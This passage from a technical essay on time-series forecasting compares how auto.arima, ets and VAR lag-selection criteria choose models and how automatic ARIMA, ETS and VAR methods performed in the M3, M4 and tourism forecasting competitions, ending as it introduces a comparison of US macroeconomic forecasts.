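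Forecasters can partly protect a joint model against shifts in means and trends by using differencing or intercept corrections, which Hendry (2008) discusses in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*. The simplest intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. This removes a constant bias but also brings in last month's noise, which doubles the one-step MSE if no break has occurred. In the example with $m = 2$, the correction would leave the error-correction model's MSE at 2.00, because the added noise would raise the MSE by as much as removing the bias would lower it.

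Including many lags is another way to protect forecasts against a break in the mean. Demetrescu and Hassler (2013), in *(When) Do Long Autoregressions Account for Changes in Parameters?*, studied single-series autoregressions whose number of lags grows with the sample. When the analyst ignores a break in the mean, the sum of the estimated coefficients approaches 1, so the model behaves as if it had a unit root and its forecasts adapt to the new mean. *(Structural) VAR models with ignored changes in mean and volatility* (2024) extends the analysis to long VARs. The drawback in a VAR is that each additional lag adds $K$ coefficients to every equation, compared with one in a separate autoregression.

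## How automatic selection works, and what it did in the M competitions

Choosing ARIMA models by hand is impractical for a collection as large as 77 tourism regions, so studies that compare these families usually let software choose the form of each model. Their results therefore depend on the selection algorithm as well as on the family, and the algorithms for separate and joint models are very different.

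Most of them use information criteria. For a model with $k$ estimated parameters (including the error variance) and maximised likelihood $L$ on $T$ observations, the common ones are

$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2k, \qquad \text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2k(k+1)}{T-k-1}, \qquad \text{BIC} = -2\log L + k\log T.$$

Lower values of AIC, AICc and BIC are better. A useless coefficient fits some noise, which lowers the error variance in the training data by about $1/T$ on average. It also adds the estimation error described in the previous section. AIC's penalty of 2 per parameter offsets both effects. AICc adds a correction for short series, and BIC has a larger penalty than AIC for any series of eight or more observations.

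### How auto.arima() picks an ARIMA model

Hyndman and Khandakar (2008), in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*, describe the algorithm behind R's `auto.arima()`. Their article uses AIC, but the current default is AICc. The steps are:

1. For seasonal data, decide whether to difference each value against the same season a year earlier. The 2008 version used a statistical test of whether the seasonal pattern changes over time. The current version measures how strong the pattern is.
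2. Apply a KPSS test, whose null hypothesis is that the series is stationary. If the test rejects this, difference the series and test again, up to two differences.
3. With the differencing fixed at $d$, fit ARIMA(2,$d$,2), ARIMA(0,$d$,0), ARIMA(1,$d$,0) and ARIMA(0,$d$,1), with extra seasonal terms if the data are seasonal. Keep the one with the lowest AICc.
4. Fit its neighbours, which have one more or one fewer autoregressive or moving-average term, or both, or which add or drop the constant. Move to any neighbour with a lower AICc and repeat until there isn't one.

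A seasonal model has up to 17 neighbours and a non-seasonal one up to nine. For example, if ARIMA(0,1,1) with a constant is the best model in step 3, the only new models to try are ARIMA(0,1,2), ARIMA(1,1,1), ARIMA(1,1,2) and the same ARIMA(0,1,1) without its constant. This is much faster than fitting every model, but the search can stop at one that is better than its neighbours and worse than a more distant model.

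AICc can't choose the number of differences, because the likelihood describes the differenced data, so models with $d=0$ and $d=1$ are fitted to different data sets. Hyndman and Khandakar use KPSS tests instead, because most other unit-root tests take a unit root as the null hypothesis and so tend to result in more differencing. They think too much differencing harms forecasts, though they note that Hendry disagrees. The shifts in mean described in the previous section are one reason to agree with Hendry.

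The AICc correction is large for short series. For example, a yearly series of 14 observations has 13 left after differencing once. An ARIMA(2,1,2) with a constant has six parameters and a total penalty of 26, while a random walk with a constant has two parameters and a penalty of 5.2. The larger model has a lower AICc only if it reduces $-2\log L$ by more than 20.8, compared with 8 under plain AIC.

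Automatic selection also depends on the software's defaults, so "automatic ARIMA" in two papers may mean two different procedures. For series longer than 150 observations, `auto.arima()` uses an approximate fit during the search and an exact one only for the final model. On the expanding windows of the tourism data, it would switch to the approximate fit during the search partway through the evaluation. The newer R package fable has its own automatic function, `ARIMA()`. R Documentation's *ARIMA {fable}* says that this function allows at most six autoregressive and moving-average terms in total by default, a limit that `auto.arima()` doesn't apply in its stepwise search. R Works' *Down a Rabbit Hole with ARIMA Models* (2025) describes the author's surprise at fable's results on a series of electricity use, after fitting the same series with `auto.arima()`.

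### How ets() picks an exponential smoothing model

The `ets()` function is simpler. It fits every admissible model and keeps the one with the lowest AICc. For each model, it estimates the smoothing weights together with the starting level, slope and seasonal values. It needs no unit-root test because all ETS models are non-stationary.

Combining the possible forms of error, trend and seasonality gives 30 models. R excludes those whose forecast variance can become infinite and, by default, those with multiplicative trends, which can produce explosive forecasts (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2022, *fETSmcs*). That leaves 15 models for monthly or quarterly data and six for yearly data. If a series contains zeros or negative values, only models with purely additive components are safe.

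In one of Hyndman and Khandakar's examples, 125 monthly values of the ten-year US government bond yield, the two searches chose different models that behave similarly. `auto.arima()` chose an ARIMA(0,1,1) with $\theta_1 = 0.32$, which is equivalent to simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 1.32$, since $\theta_1 = \alpha - 1$. `ets()` keeps $\alpha$ below 1, and it chose a damped trend instead, with $\alpha$ almost exactly 1. When the yield is one point above the forecast, the ARIMA model raises its forecasts for every future month by 1.32 points. The ETS model raises next month's forecast by 1.08 points and those for the distant future by 1.39.

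### How software picks the lags of a VAR

For a VAR, R's `VARselect()` fits the whole system with one lag, two lags and so on up to a maximum set by the user, always on the same observations. R Documentation's *VARselect {vars}* describes the output as one optimal lag number for each criterion. Leaving out constants, the criteria have the form

$$\log\det\hat\Sigma_p + c_T\,\frac{pK^2}{T},$$

where $\hat\Sigma_p$ is the estimated covariance matrix of the errors with $p$ lags. AIC sets $c_T = 2$, BIC sets $c_T = \log T$, and the Hannan–Quinn criterion falls between them with $c_T = 2\log\log T$.

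`auto.arima()` and `ets()` can choose a different model form for each region, while the usual VAR routine picks a single lag length for all of them. If one series out of ten needs five lags and the rest need one, a five-lag VAR has 40 more coefficients in every equation than a one-lag VAR. With 100 observations, the extra coefficients raise the estimation factor from 1.11 to 1.51, according to the large-sample approximation in the previous section.

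The routine also leaves the user to choose the variables and differencing and to handle any cointegration. For one tourism region, there are $2^{76}$ possible sets of other regions to include. Zero restrictions and shrinkage automate part of this choice, but many comparisons use a plain VAR on variables the researcher chose.

Which criterion to use depends heavily on the number of series, $K$, and the number of observations, $T$. In large samples, the chance that adding one unnecessary lag improves the AIC is about 16% for a single series, 9% for two series and 0.2% for five, because each lag adds a much larger total penalty in a larger system. *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion* (Hellstern and Shojaie, 2025) reports simulations consistent with this. For a single series with two true lags, AIC selected the right number only about 60% of the time,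 even with 5,000 observations. For a ten-series VAR with three true lags, it was almost always right from 2,000 observations upwards. BIC and Hannan–Quinn are guaranteed to find the true order given enough data, but they did poorly in small samples of the ten-series system.

Most forecasters have closer to 100 observations than 2,000, and AIC can fail badly with so few. Suppose ten series follow a VAR(1), and the user allows up to eight lags. With eight lags, each equation has 81 coefficients for 100 observations, so it fits the training data very closely. By the standard regression approximation, the seven useless lags lower $\log\det\hat\Sigma$ by about 18 on average. AIC adds a penalty of 14 for those lags, so it would usually choose eight lags over one, while BIC adds 32 and would choose one. By the same approximation, the one-step MSE is 1.12 times the error variance with one lag and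 5.5 times with eight.

BIC errs in the other direction, by leaving out lags that would improve the forecasts. In the same system, adding a second lag improves forecasts, despite the extra estimation error, if it lowers the true error variance of each series by more than about 11%. AIC would typically include the lag if the reduction were above 7%, and BIC only if it were above 28%.

OTexts recommends BIC for choosing the number of lags in a VAR because AICc, the default in the software it uses, tends to choose many. However, in its consumption and income example, the one-lag model selected by BIC left significant autocorrelation in the consumption errors, while the five-lag model selected by AICc did not. An explicit rule does seem to help. Webb's *Toward More Accurate Macroeconomic Forecasts from Vector Autoregressions* attributes better forecasts from a small VAR to a clear-cut rule for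 setting its lag lengths.

Hellstern and Shojaie propose another criterion. With unlimited data, the summed squared error of a VAR falls with each lag up to the true order and is flat afterwards. Their method estimates how much the sample error still falls between a maximum order $p_{\max}$ and $2p_{\max}$, where any fall should be noise, and scales this up into a penalty per lag. They report that it did better than AIC, BIC and Hannan–Quinn in simulations with misspecified models and in forecasts of COVID-19 outcomes in New York City. The method is harder to use on short series because the user must fit $2p_{\max}$ lags, which for ten series and $p_{\max}=4$ means 80 lag coefficients per equation. It also sums squared errors over the series, so series with large values dominate unless the user standardises the data first.

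### Comparing models from different families

Comparing ETS and ARIMA models by information criteria can be very misleading, as one of Hyndman and Khandakar's examples shows. They apply their automatic selection functions for both families to 55 annual figures for US electricity generation. The chosen ARIMA model has an AICc of 580.5, and the chosen ETS model has an AICc of 635.3. If both models belonged to the same family, a difference that large would be overwhelming evidence for the one with the lower AICc.

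The gap between the ETS and ARIMA scores here arises mostly because `ets()` leaves constant terms out of the likelihood. For 55 observations these come to $55(1 + \log(2\pi/55)) = -64.3$, and including them would bring the ETS figure down to 571, below that of the ARIMA model. The two scores would still measure different things, because the ETS likelihood is for 55 annual values given an estimated starting level and slope, while the ARIMA likelihood is for 54 annual changes. (The point forecasts for 2013, ten years ahead, differ by less than 4%, but the ETS model's 95% interval is nearly four times as wide.) The VAR criterion also differs because it measures the joint fit to all $K$ series.

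Rolling-origin evaluation avoids the problem. In an OTexts example using Australian air passenger numbers, it gave a one-step MSE of 7.86 for ETS and 9.62 for ARIMA. The code reruns `ets()` and `auto.arima()` at each origin, so it tests the selection procedure as well as the selected models.

### The M3 competition

The best-known tests of automatic forecasting are the M competitions, named after the researcher Spyros Makridakis. M3, published in 2000, used 3,003 yearly, quarterly, monthly and other series from business, economics and demography. Entrants forecast six steps ahead for yearly data, eight for quarterly and 18 for monthly.

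Hyndman later ran `ets()` and `auto.arima()` on all the M3 series and recalculated the scores of several original entries. The table gives averages over all series and horizons.

| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| ETS, by `ets()` | 13.07 | 1.43 |
| ARIMA, by `auto.arima()` | 13.57 | 1.45 |
| Average of those two forecasts | 12.77 | 1.40 |
| Theta | 12.76 | 1.39 |
| ARIMA, by ForecastPro | 13.72 | 1.54 |
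| ARIMA, by Autobox (three entries) | 13.82 to 15.46 | 1.51 to 1.69 |

Theta, the most accurate original entry overall, is equivalent to a form of simple exponential smoothing with a fixed drift. ForecastPro and Autobox are commercial programs.

ARIMA and ETS differ by 0.02 in MASE, while the ARIMA entries range from 1.45 to 1.69. How a program searched for an ARIMA model made far more difference than whether it used ARIMA or ETS. Part of that range may reflect hindsight, since the commercial entrants forecast without knowing the outcomes, and `auto.arima()` appeared years after the outcomes were public.

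Averaging the ETS and ARIMA forecasts was better than using either alone, and it avoids the choice between the two families. If two methods have errors of equal variance with correlation $\rho$, the average has an MSE of $(1+\rho)/2$ times that of either one. The average's MASE was 3% below 1.44, the midpoint of the two methods' MASEs. If the errors were normal, that reduction would correspond to a correlation of about 0.89. The two methods make mostly the same mistakes, but averaging them still improves accuracy for almost no effort.

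Earlier work on M3 found exponential smoothing more accurate for seasonal data and ARIMA more accurate for annual data. According to Hyndman and Khandakar, automatic exponential smoothing was particularly good up to about six periods ahead, and beat every other M3 method on short-term forecasts of seasonal series. Hyndman suggested that ARIMA's much larger set of seasonal models might make its forecasts less accurate by adding uncertainty about which model to use.

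### M4 and the Monash archive

M4, which ran from January to May 2018, was much bigger, with 100,000 series (University of Nicosia, *M4 competition*). In *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive*, Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues (2021) ran ETS and ARIMA from R's forecast package on both M3 and M4, with one forecast origin per series. Their runs are separate from the official competition benchmarks.

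| Data | Steps ahead | Mean MASE, ETS | Mean MASE, ARIMA | Median MASE, ETS | Median MASE, ARIMA | Mean sMAPE, ETS | Mean sMAPE, ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M3 yearly | 1–6 | 2.860 | 3.417 | 1.907 | 2.003 | 17.00 | 18.84 |
| M3 quarterly | 1–8 | 1.170 | 1.240 | 0.855 | 0.917 | 9.68 | 10.24 |
| M3 monthly | 1–18 | 0.865 | 0.873 | 0.712 | 0.704 | 14.14 | 14.24 |
| M4 yearly | 1–6 | 3.444 | 3.876 | 2.329 | 2.753 | 15.36 | 16.03 |
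| M4 quarterly | 1–8 | 1.161 | 1.228 | 0.886 | 0.925 | 10.29 | 10.52 |
| M4 monthly | 1–18 | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.736 | 0.727 | 13.53 | 13.08 |
| M4 daily | 1–14 | 1.239 | 1.179 | 0.859 | 0.867 | 3.13 | 3.01 |

ETS has the lower mean MASE in every row except the last. But I would call the two methods tied on the 48,000 monthly M4 series, because ETS is ahead by 1.5% on mean MASE, while ARIMA is ahead by about 1% on median MASE and 3% on sMAPE.

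The yearly results look more decisive, and they contradict the earlier finding that ARIMA was better on annual M3 data. On the yearly M3 series, ARIMA's mean error is 19% higher than ETS's, but its median error is only 5% higher, so much of the gap comes from a minority of very poor ARIMA forecasts. Some of these series have only 14 observations before the forecast period. The yearly gap doesn't fit Hyndman's suggestion very well, because the choice of ARIMA models is widest for monthly data, where the gap almost disappears.

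The M3 rows also differ from Hyndman's own run. They give an average MASE of 1.40 for ETS and 1.55 for ARIMA across the yearly, quarterly and monthly series, a gap of 0.15, compared with 0.02 in Hyndman's run. The 174 remaining M3 series can't explain the difference, because ARIMA's MASE on them would have to be about 2.1 lower than that of ETS, which is more than the whole error of a typical forecast. Different versions or settings of `auto.arima()` are a more likely explanation. ETS results seem easier to reproduce, since Qi and colleagues ran `ets()` on the yearly, quarterly and monthly M4 series and got the same three mean MASE values to three decimals.

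ETS errors grew with the forecast horizon. For monthly series, MASE was 0.65 for months 1 to 6, 0.97 for months 7 to 12 and 1.23 for months 13 to 18. For quarterly series, it rose from 0.77 over the first three quarters to 1.60 over the last two, and for yearly series, from 1.93 over the first two years to 4.94 over the last two. The overall monthly score therefore mostly reflects forecasts more than six months ahead, so a method that is more accurate in the first few months could easily have a worse overall score.

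### Changing the selection rule

The Monash results include both `ets()`, which selects a form of exponential smoothing automatically, and simple exponential smoothing, which has a fixed form. On M4, `ets()` had a mean MASE 13% lower than simple smoothing for yearly series and 18% lower for quarterly and monthly series, where simple smoothing cannot represent a seasonal pattern. For daily series, its mean MASE was 7% higher.

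*Exponential Smoothing Model Selection for Forecasting* (Billah, King and colleagues, 2006) compared three ways of choosing a model on simulated data and the M3 series: testing candidates on a withheld part of the sample, always using the most general model, and using an information criterion. The AIC, an information criterion, performed best. Hyndman and Khandakar point out that a withheld sample often contains too few forecast errors for a reliable choice.

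Qi and colleagues replaced AICc with machine-learning classifiers. They simulated 240,000 series from known ETS models, calculated 59 features of each (such as the strength of its trend and seasonality), and trained classifiers to predict the form of the error, trend and seasonal components. On 48,000 simulated series kept for testing, the classifiers identified the full model correctly 63.5% of the time, compared with 55.5% for AICc. Trend was the hardest component for both methods to identify. The test favours the classifiers somewhat, because the same simulation produced their training data.

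On real data the gain was small. Mean MASE on M4 fell from 3.444 to 3.381 for yearly series, from 1.161 to 1.160 for quarterly and from 0.948 to 0.935 for monthly. The paper describes the improvement over all 18 months as significant, but in its own Diebold–Mariano tests the new forecasts were significantly better for 22.8% of monthly series and significantly worse for 22.2%. The mean score of the prediction intervals got worse at every frequency. The clearest benefit was the drop in computing time from 5,782 seconds to 955, not counting training.

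AICc picked the wrong ETS form for nearly half of the simulated series. Another method picked the right form more often, but its forecasts were hardly any more accurate. Closely related ETS forms often give similar forecasts, and for a short series, a model that is too simple can forecast better than the model that generated the data.

Forecasters can also choose between models by simulation. They fit each model to the data, generate artificial series from each fitted model, then refit all the models to those series and compare their forecasts. A model that forecasts well even on data generated by its rival is a safe choice. The procedure needs no likelihoods, so it can compare a VAR with separate ARIMA models. It can also be used to see how the choice would change with a longer sample. In a small experiment on choosing between an AR(1) and an ARMA(1,1), AIC was very hard to beat with large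 samples and normal errors, and simulation was competitive only in small samples.

All these rules choose a single model for all horizons, although information criteria measure one-step fit and model rankings can change further ahead. González and Parada (2026), in *An Adaptive Model Selection Framework for Demand Forecasting under Horizon-Induced Degradation*, try to account for this by projecting each model's test errors forward to the user's chosen horizon, then weighting several error measures according to how variable and intermittent the demand is. They tested the method on Walmart, M3, M4 and M5 data up to 12 steps ahead. It picked the best model for a particular horizon more often, but its overall accuracy was statistically equivalent to that of the best rule using a single error measure.

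### No VAR among the benchmarks

The M3 and M4 results provide a lot of evidence on how ETS compares with ARIMA, but no direct evidence on how separate models compare with joint ones. Neither the standard benchmarks nor the seven methods that Godahewa and colleagues ran included a VAR. They describe the M3 and M4 collections as mostly unrelated single series, so a VAR would have been hard to include and would have had few relationships between series to model.

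The closest they come to a joint method is a pooled regression, which estimates one set of lag coefficients from all the series in a data set, then forecasts each series from its own past. Pooling reduces the estimation error that makes VARs less accurate, but it can't use a busy month in one region to forecast the next month in another. The pooled regression did worse than ETS on monthly M4 data, with a mean MASE of 1.080 against 0.948, but better on 2,674 series of car-part sales, with 0.755 against 0.925.

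M5, held in 2020, was closer to the problem of forecasting related series because it used Walmart sales of products that share stores and departments. The organisers' benchmarks included automatically selected exponential smoothing and ARIMA models. The most accurate benchmark used exponential smoothing to forecast sales of each product in each store, then added up the forecasts to get the totals. The winning entry used gradient-boosted trees (a machine-learning method that combines many small decision trees) trained on many series at once. The standard benchmarks again included no VAR, though researchers have since tried vector exponential smoothing on M5 data.

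## The tourism forecasting competition

Unlike M3 and M4, the tourism forecasting competition included VARs. *The tourism forecasting competition* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2011) compared many methods on 366 monthly, 427 quarterly and 518 yearly series of tourism demand. (The 2008 working paper of the same title lists 380 monthly and 530 yearly series.) Tourism bodies supplied some of the data, and academics supplied the rest from earlier studies. Part of the data came with explanatory variables, so the competition could also test models that use them.

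Economists usually explain tourist arrivals by incomes in the visitors' home countries and by prices at the destination, relative to prices at home and in competing destinations. An autoregressive distributed lag model regresses arrivals on past arrivals and on current and past values of these explanatory variables. A time-varying parameter model lets the regression coefficients change over time. A VAR models arrivals and the explanatory variables jointly.

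A regression that includes income in the same year can forecast next year's arrivals only if someone supplies a value for next year's income. A VAR that includes income doesn't need this value, because it has its own equation for forecasting income.

Athanasopoulos and colleagues found that pure time series methods, which use only the history of demand, were more accurate than models with explanatory variables. On monthly and quarterly data, three fully automatic algorithms gave accurate point forecasts, and two also gave prediction intervals that contained about the right share of outcomes. On yearly data, naïve forecasts were hard to beat.

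### Rerunning the single-series methods

The explanatory variables aren't public (Ellis, *Tourism competition data*, 2016), so outsiders can rerun the single-series methods but not the VARs. The table shows results from later versions of `auto.arima()` and `ets()`. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) is the average of $100\,|y_t - \hat{y}_t|/|y_t|$. The naïve forecasts for monthly and quarterly data are seasonal.

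| Data | Steps ahead | MAPE, ARIMA | MAPE, ETS | MAPE, naïve | MASE, ARIMA | MASE, ETS | MASE, naïve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 1 | 18.74 | 18.07 | 19.89 | 1.08 | 1.25 | 1.29 |
| Monthly | 1–3 | 20.33 | 17.92 | 20.70 | 1.31 | 1.33 | 1.42 |
| Monthly | 1–12 | 22.70 | 19.64 | 21.38 | 1.38 | 1.34 | 1.45 |
| Monthly | 1–24 | 26.13 | 21.06 | 22.56 | 1.60 | 1.54 | 1.63 |
| Quarterly | 1 | 13.35 | 11.59 | 13.95 | 1.20 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
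| Quarterly | 1–4 | 14.05 | 12.97 | 14.19 | 1.31 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| Quarterly | 1–8 | 16.47 | 15.31 | 16.46 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 1.70 |
| Yearly | 1 | 26.28 | 23.02 | 21.47 | 1.82 | 1.64 | 1.58 |
| Yearly | 1–4 | 30.62 | 24.92 | 23.61 | 3.19 | 3.00 | 3.01 |

The naïve MAPEs are identical to those published in 2011. The other figures differ, probably because the software has changed and the MASE denominator can be calculated in more than one way.

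One month ahead, ARIMA's MASE is 14% lower than that of ETS. The two are level at two months, and by six months ETS is ahead, with a MASE of 1.41 against 1.56 for ARIMA. I wouldn't put much weight on the one-month result, because a single unusual month could produce a lead like this. Each series has only one forecast origin, and many of the monthly series may come from the same source and end in the same month, since at least half of them have between 330 and 333 observations.

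ARIMA also looks much worse on MAPE than on MASE. Over 24 months, its MAPE is 16% above the naïve forecast's, although its MASE is slightly lower. A few very high forecasts could explain the difference, because a forecast that is far too high can miss by several hundred per cent, while a positive forecast that is too low can't miss by more than 100%. Tourism data are prone to such errors, as many of the series vary a lot in size or are often zero. *Continuous Horizon Forecasting* (2026) classes 36% of them as erratic or intermittent, whereas none of the M3 series is intermittent.

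On yearly data, neither ARIMA nor ETS improves more than trivially on the naïve forecast. One yearly series shows why improving on it is difficult. The series fell by 32% in 2003, the last year before the forecast period, and rose by 45% in 2004. The naïve forecast for 2004 was 31% too low, but any method that extrapolated the fall would have missed by more. Still, the Theta method had a MASE of 2.73 over four years in the same rerun, 9% below the naïve forecast's, although its MAPE was only about 1% lower.

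Later methods improved on these results without explanatory variables. In an open competition on the same data, the winner of the monthly and quarterly part used a weighted average of statistical methods. In *Forecasting with time series imaging*, Li, Kang and Li (2019) averaged nine standard methods, including automatic ARIMA and ETS, with weights based on images of each series. Their combined forecasts outperformed the competition's top methods. *N-BEATS* (2019) reports that its neural network had an average error 11.5% below that of automatic ARIMA.

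### Why economic drivers might not help

A driver can have a strong effect on demand and still add little to a forecast. Suppose demand $y_t$ equals an income index $x_t$ plus noise, and income is a random walk:

$$y_t = x_t + e_t, \qquad x_t = x_{t-1} + v_t,$$

where the errors are independent with variance 1. If the coefficients are known, a forecaster who is given the actual future income has an MSE of 1 at every horizon. A VAR has to forecast income, and its best forecast is the latest value, so its one-step MSE is 2. The best forecast from past demand alone is simple exponential smoothing with $\alpha = 0.62$, which has an MSE of 2.62.

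| Steps ahead | Future income known | VAR | Exponential smoothing | VAR's lead over smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.62 | 24% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.62 | 11% |
| 8 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 9.62 | 6% |

Studies that give models the actual future values of their explanatory variables therefore make those models look far more accurate than they would be in practice. In this example, knowing future income cuts the one-step MSE by 62% relative to exponential smoothing, but a forecaster who doesn't know future income could cut it by only 24%.

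Estimation error can cancel the rest of the gain. The median yearly series in the competition has 27 observations, of which the last four are for testing. This leaves 22 usable years for a one-lag VAR of demand and three drivers, which has five coefficients per equation. The regression formula used earlier for estimation error gives a factor of about 1.31. If only income mattered, this would raise the VAR's one-step MSE from 2 to 2.61. That is no better than exponential smoothing, before allowing for the small increase in smoothing's MSE from estimating $\alpha$.

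The competition's result is good evidence that adding economic drivers, by VAR or otherwise, tends not to improve tourism forecasts. It is much weaker evidence about joint models of related series, because its VARs modelled tourism demand together with its economic drivers rather than modelling several tourist flows together. The public data don't allow a sensible test of links between destinations, because a series may have only a code and no description of what it measures. Studies of vector exponential smoothing for tourist arrivals and of Australian visitor nights come closer to testing joint models of related series.

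Models with economic drivers have done better in at least one comparison. Song, Smeral and colleagues (2008), in *Tourism forecasting*, estimated models for 25 destinations on quarterly data from 1980 to early 2005 and tested them on the next eight quarters. A time-varying parameter model was the most accurate for short-term forecasts, and the naïve forecast was the most accurate up to two years ahead. This fits the example, in which the drivers help most at short horizons. According to Cao (2022), in *Vector Autoregressive Models*, a chapter of a book on tourism econometrics, the same study found that VARs without Bayesian shrinkage were less accurate than single-series models. Economic drivers may therefore contain some useful information that a VAR with fixed coefficients does not capture, though eight quarters is a very short test period.

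### Classic, global and Bayesian VARs for Thailand

Cao's own comparison tests whether shrinkage or data from other countries can improve the VAR's forecasts. The data cover 24 economies from 2000 to 2019, but the accuracy test covers only Thailand. The models forecast real tourism exports, which measure what foreign visitors spend. The classic VAR models these exports together with Thailand's GDP and consumer prices.

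With three variables for each of 24 countries, a one-lag VAR on everything would have 73 coefficients per equation. Cao fitted the models to windows of 60 quarters, so least squares couldn't estimate it. A global VAR (GVAR) gets round this by replacing the other 23 countries with averages weighted by their trade with Thailand:

$$x^*_{t} = \sum_j w_j x_{j,t}.$$

Thailand's equations contain lags of its own three variables and current and past values of the three foreign averages. The forecaster builds a small model like this for each country, then combines them into one system. Because one of the foreign averages is tourism exports, the GVAR links each country's tourism to that of others, unlike a VAR of one country's demand and its drivers.

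The Bayesian versions use the Minnesota prior, which shrinks the coefficient on each variable's own latest value towards 1 and all other lag coefficients towards 0, with stronger shrinkage for older lags. The forecasts range from those of a random walk, possibly with drift, when shrinkage is very strong to those of an ordinary VAR when it is very weak.

These are the MAPEs for Thailand, in per cent, for the 12 quarters from 2017 to 2019:

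| Method | 1 quarter ahead | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naïve (no change) | 2.19 | 3.36 | 4.27 | 5.09 | 10.92 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 2.39 | 3.63 | 4.73 | 6.47 | 14.29 |
| ETS | 2.17 | 3.89 | 5.34 | 6.78 | 10.11 |
| Classic VAR | 3.00 | 5.35 | 6.88 | 8.64 | 15.31 |
| Global VAR | 2.95 | 5.70 | 7.59 | 9.81 | 22.41 |
| Bayesian VAR | 2.02 | 3.76 | 5.09 | 6.56 | 9.57 |
| Bayesian global VAR | 2.49 | 3.66 | 4.33 | 4.15 | 11.29 |

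The classic VAR's error is 37% higher than the naïve forecast's at one quarter and 70% higher at four. The Bayesian VAR is the most accurate method at one and eight quarters, and the Bayesian GVAR is the most accurate at four. These methods also have the lowest MASE at their respective horizons. By RMSE, however, the naïve forecast is slightly more accurate than the Bayesian VAR at one quarter.

Twelve forecasts per horizon for one country are too few to rank methods with such similar accuracy. For example, the Bayesian GVAR was more accurate four quarters ahead than three, which is probably luck. The poor results for the classic VAR and the GVAR are more convincing because the shortfalls are large and other studies found similar results. Cao cites Gunter and Zekan's 2021 study of air passenger numbers, in which a GVAR ranked behind VAR, naïve and ARIMA forecasts, especially beyond three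 quarters.

The GVAR did badly even though Cao's published code gives it the actual future values of the foreign variables, including foreign tourism exports in the quarter being forecast. The Bayesian GVAR forecast those variables itself and was still more accurate at every horizon. A lack of information about other countries therefore can't explain the GVAR's errors. Imprecisely estimated coefficients are a more likely cause, since the current and previous values of the foreign averages add six coefficients to every equation.

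Shrinkage may not explain all of the improvement from the classic to the Bayesian VAR, because other settings differed too. The classic VAR included a linear trend and three seasonal dummies, although the tourism series was already seasonally adjusted, and the Bayesian VAR included neither. Some of the classic VAR's extra error may come from these terms. The Bayesian VAR also used four lags, while BIC chose the classic VAR's lag length from a maximum of four. The Minnesota prior suited this series because it shrinks the model towards a random walk, and the naïve forecast was already among the best.

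Cao also treated the single-series models differently from each other. Cao selected the ARIMA model once, by AIC on data up to the end of 2014, and then only re-estimated its coefficients, whereas `ets()` selected a new model in every window. This may partly explain why ARIMA's error is larger at eight quarters, where its MAPE is 14.3% against 10.1% for ETS.

### Forecasting tourism after 2020

The COVID-19 pandemic made past tourist arrivals a poor guide to the next few quarters. In July 2020, the journal *Annals of Tourism Research* announced a new competition, which Song, Li and Cai (2022) review in *Tourism Forecasting Competition in the Time of COVID-19*. Three teams forecast visitor numbers for 20 destinations, first for 2019, whose outcomes were already known, and then for 2020 and 2021.

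The three teams tried many methods for 2019, including neural networks and, in one team, multivariate models with explanatory variables. All three then chose pure time series methods as the baseline for their pandemic forecasts. One team combined five time series models using weights learned from the data (stacking), which beat the seasonal naïve forecast by 22% on MASE for 2019. Another combined four, and the third used exponential smoothing on data aggregated over time and across series. These choices agree with the 2011 result under normal conditions, but they are not a controlled comparison with VARs.

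For 2020 and 2021, each team adjusted its baseline by judgement to produce mild, medium and severe scenarios. The organisers scored the forecasts for 2021:

| Team | MASE for 2019 | Mild scenario, 2021 | Medium scenario, 2021 | Severe scenario, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia and Pacific | 1.00 | 7.47 | 4.41 | 2.51 |
| Europe | 1.18 | 9.10 | 6.09 | 3.35 |
| Africa | 1.16 | 9.68 | 6.93 | 4.29 |

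The winning team's error varied by a factor of three depending on the scenario, far more than the teams' baseline models differed in 2019. Even the results for the severe scenarios overstate the teams' accuracy, because the organisers scored each team on whichever scenario turned out to be most accurate.

Twenty-four teams entered a second competition in 2023 to forecast Chinese tourist arrivals in 20 destinations from August 2023 to July 2024, using arrivals data up to February 2023. According to *A review of the second tourism forecasting competition for post-pandemic recovery* (2026), combinations generally outperformed single models, as in earlier competitions. But explanatory indicators improved accuracy, contrary to the 2011 finding.

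Li and Ruan (2026) describe their winning entry for point forecasts in *Recovery-Informed Forecasting Strategy Enhancement*. They fitted 13 models to pre-pandemic data and combined the forecasts to estimate how many people would have travelled without the pandemic. They scaled down the final value for each destination to get a forecast for July 2024. They estimated the starting point, June 2023, from flight data and search volumes on Baidu, China's main search engine. They then joined the two points with linear, quadratic and logistic recovery curves.

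Flight data and searches differ greatly from the incomes and prices in a conventional tourism model. They were available for months after the official arrivals figures stopped, and they reflected the reopening of China's borders, which pre-pandemic arrivals could not. They therefore held predictive information that was missing from the arrivals series' own past, which is the standard for Granger causality. But the competition doesn't show that a VAR would have been a good way to use them. Li and Ruan combined the indicators with single-series forecasts and their own judgement, and a VAR estimated mostly on data from before 2020 would have been based on little evidence about how travel recovers after a border closure.

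## Forecasting macroeconomic series

Joint models are more likely to do well with macroeconomic data. Economists expect output, unemployment, prices and interest rates to affect one another after delays of months or quarters, and Sims proposed VARs for this kind of system. But data are scarce, since even 40 years of quarterly figures give only 160 observations.

### Six methods on seven US series

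*Univariate and Multivariate ARIMA Versus Vector Autoregression Forecasting* (Bagshaw, 1987) is an early comparison from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland. Bagshaw fitted models to seven quarterly US series using data up to the end of 1979, then compared their forecasts for one to eight quarters ahead with outcomes from 1980 to mid-1986.

Multivariate ARIMA is a VARMA model that allows for differencing. Bagshaw chose the univariate and multivariate ARIMA models by hand, using autocorrelations and checks on the residuals. The VARs had six lags of every series. One VAR kept its 1979 coefficients throughout, and Bagshaw re-estimated another every quarter. Bagshaw also used two Bayesian VARs, which add shrinkage, one with fixed coefficients and one re-estimated every quarter.

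The table gives each method's average rank by RMSE over the eight horizons, where 1 is the best possible and 6 the worst.

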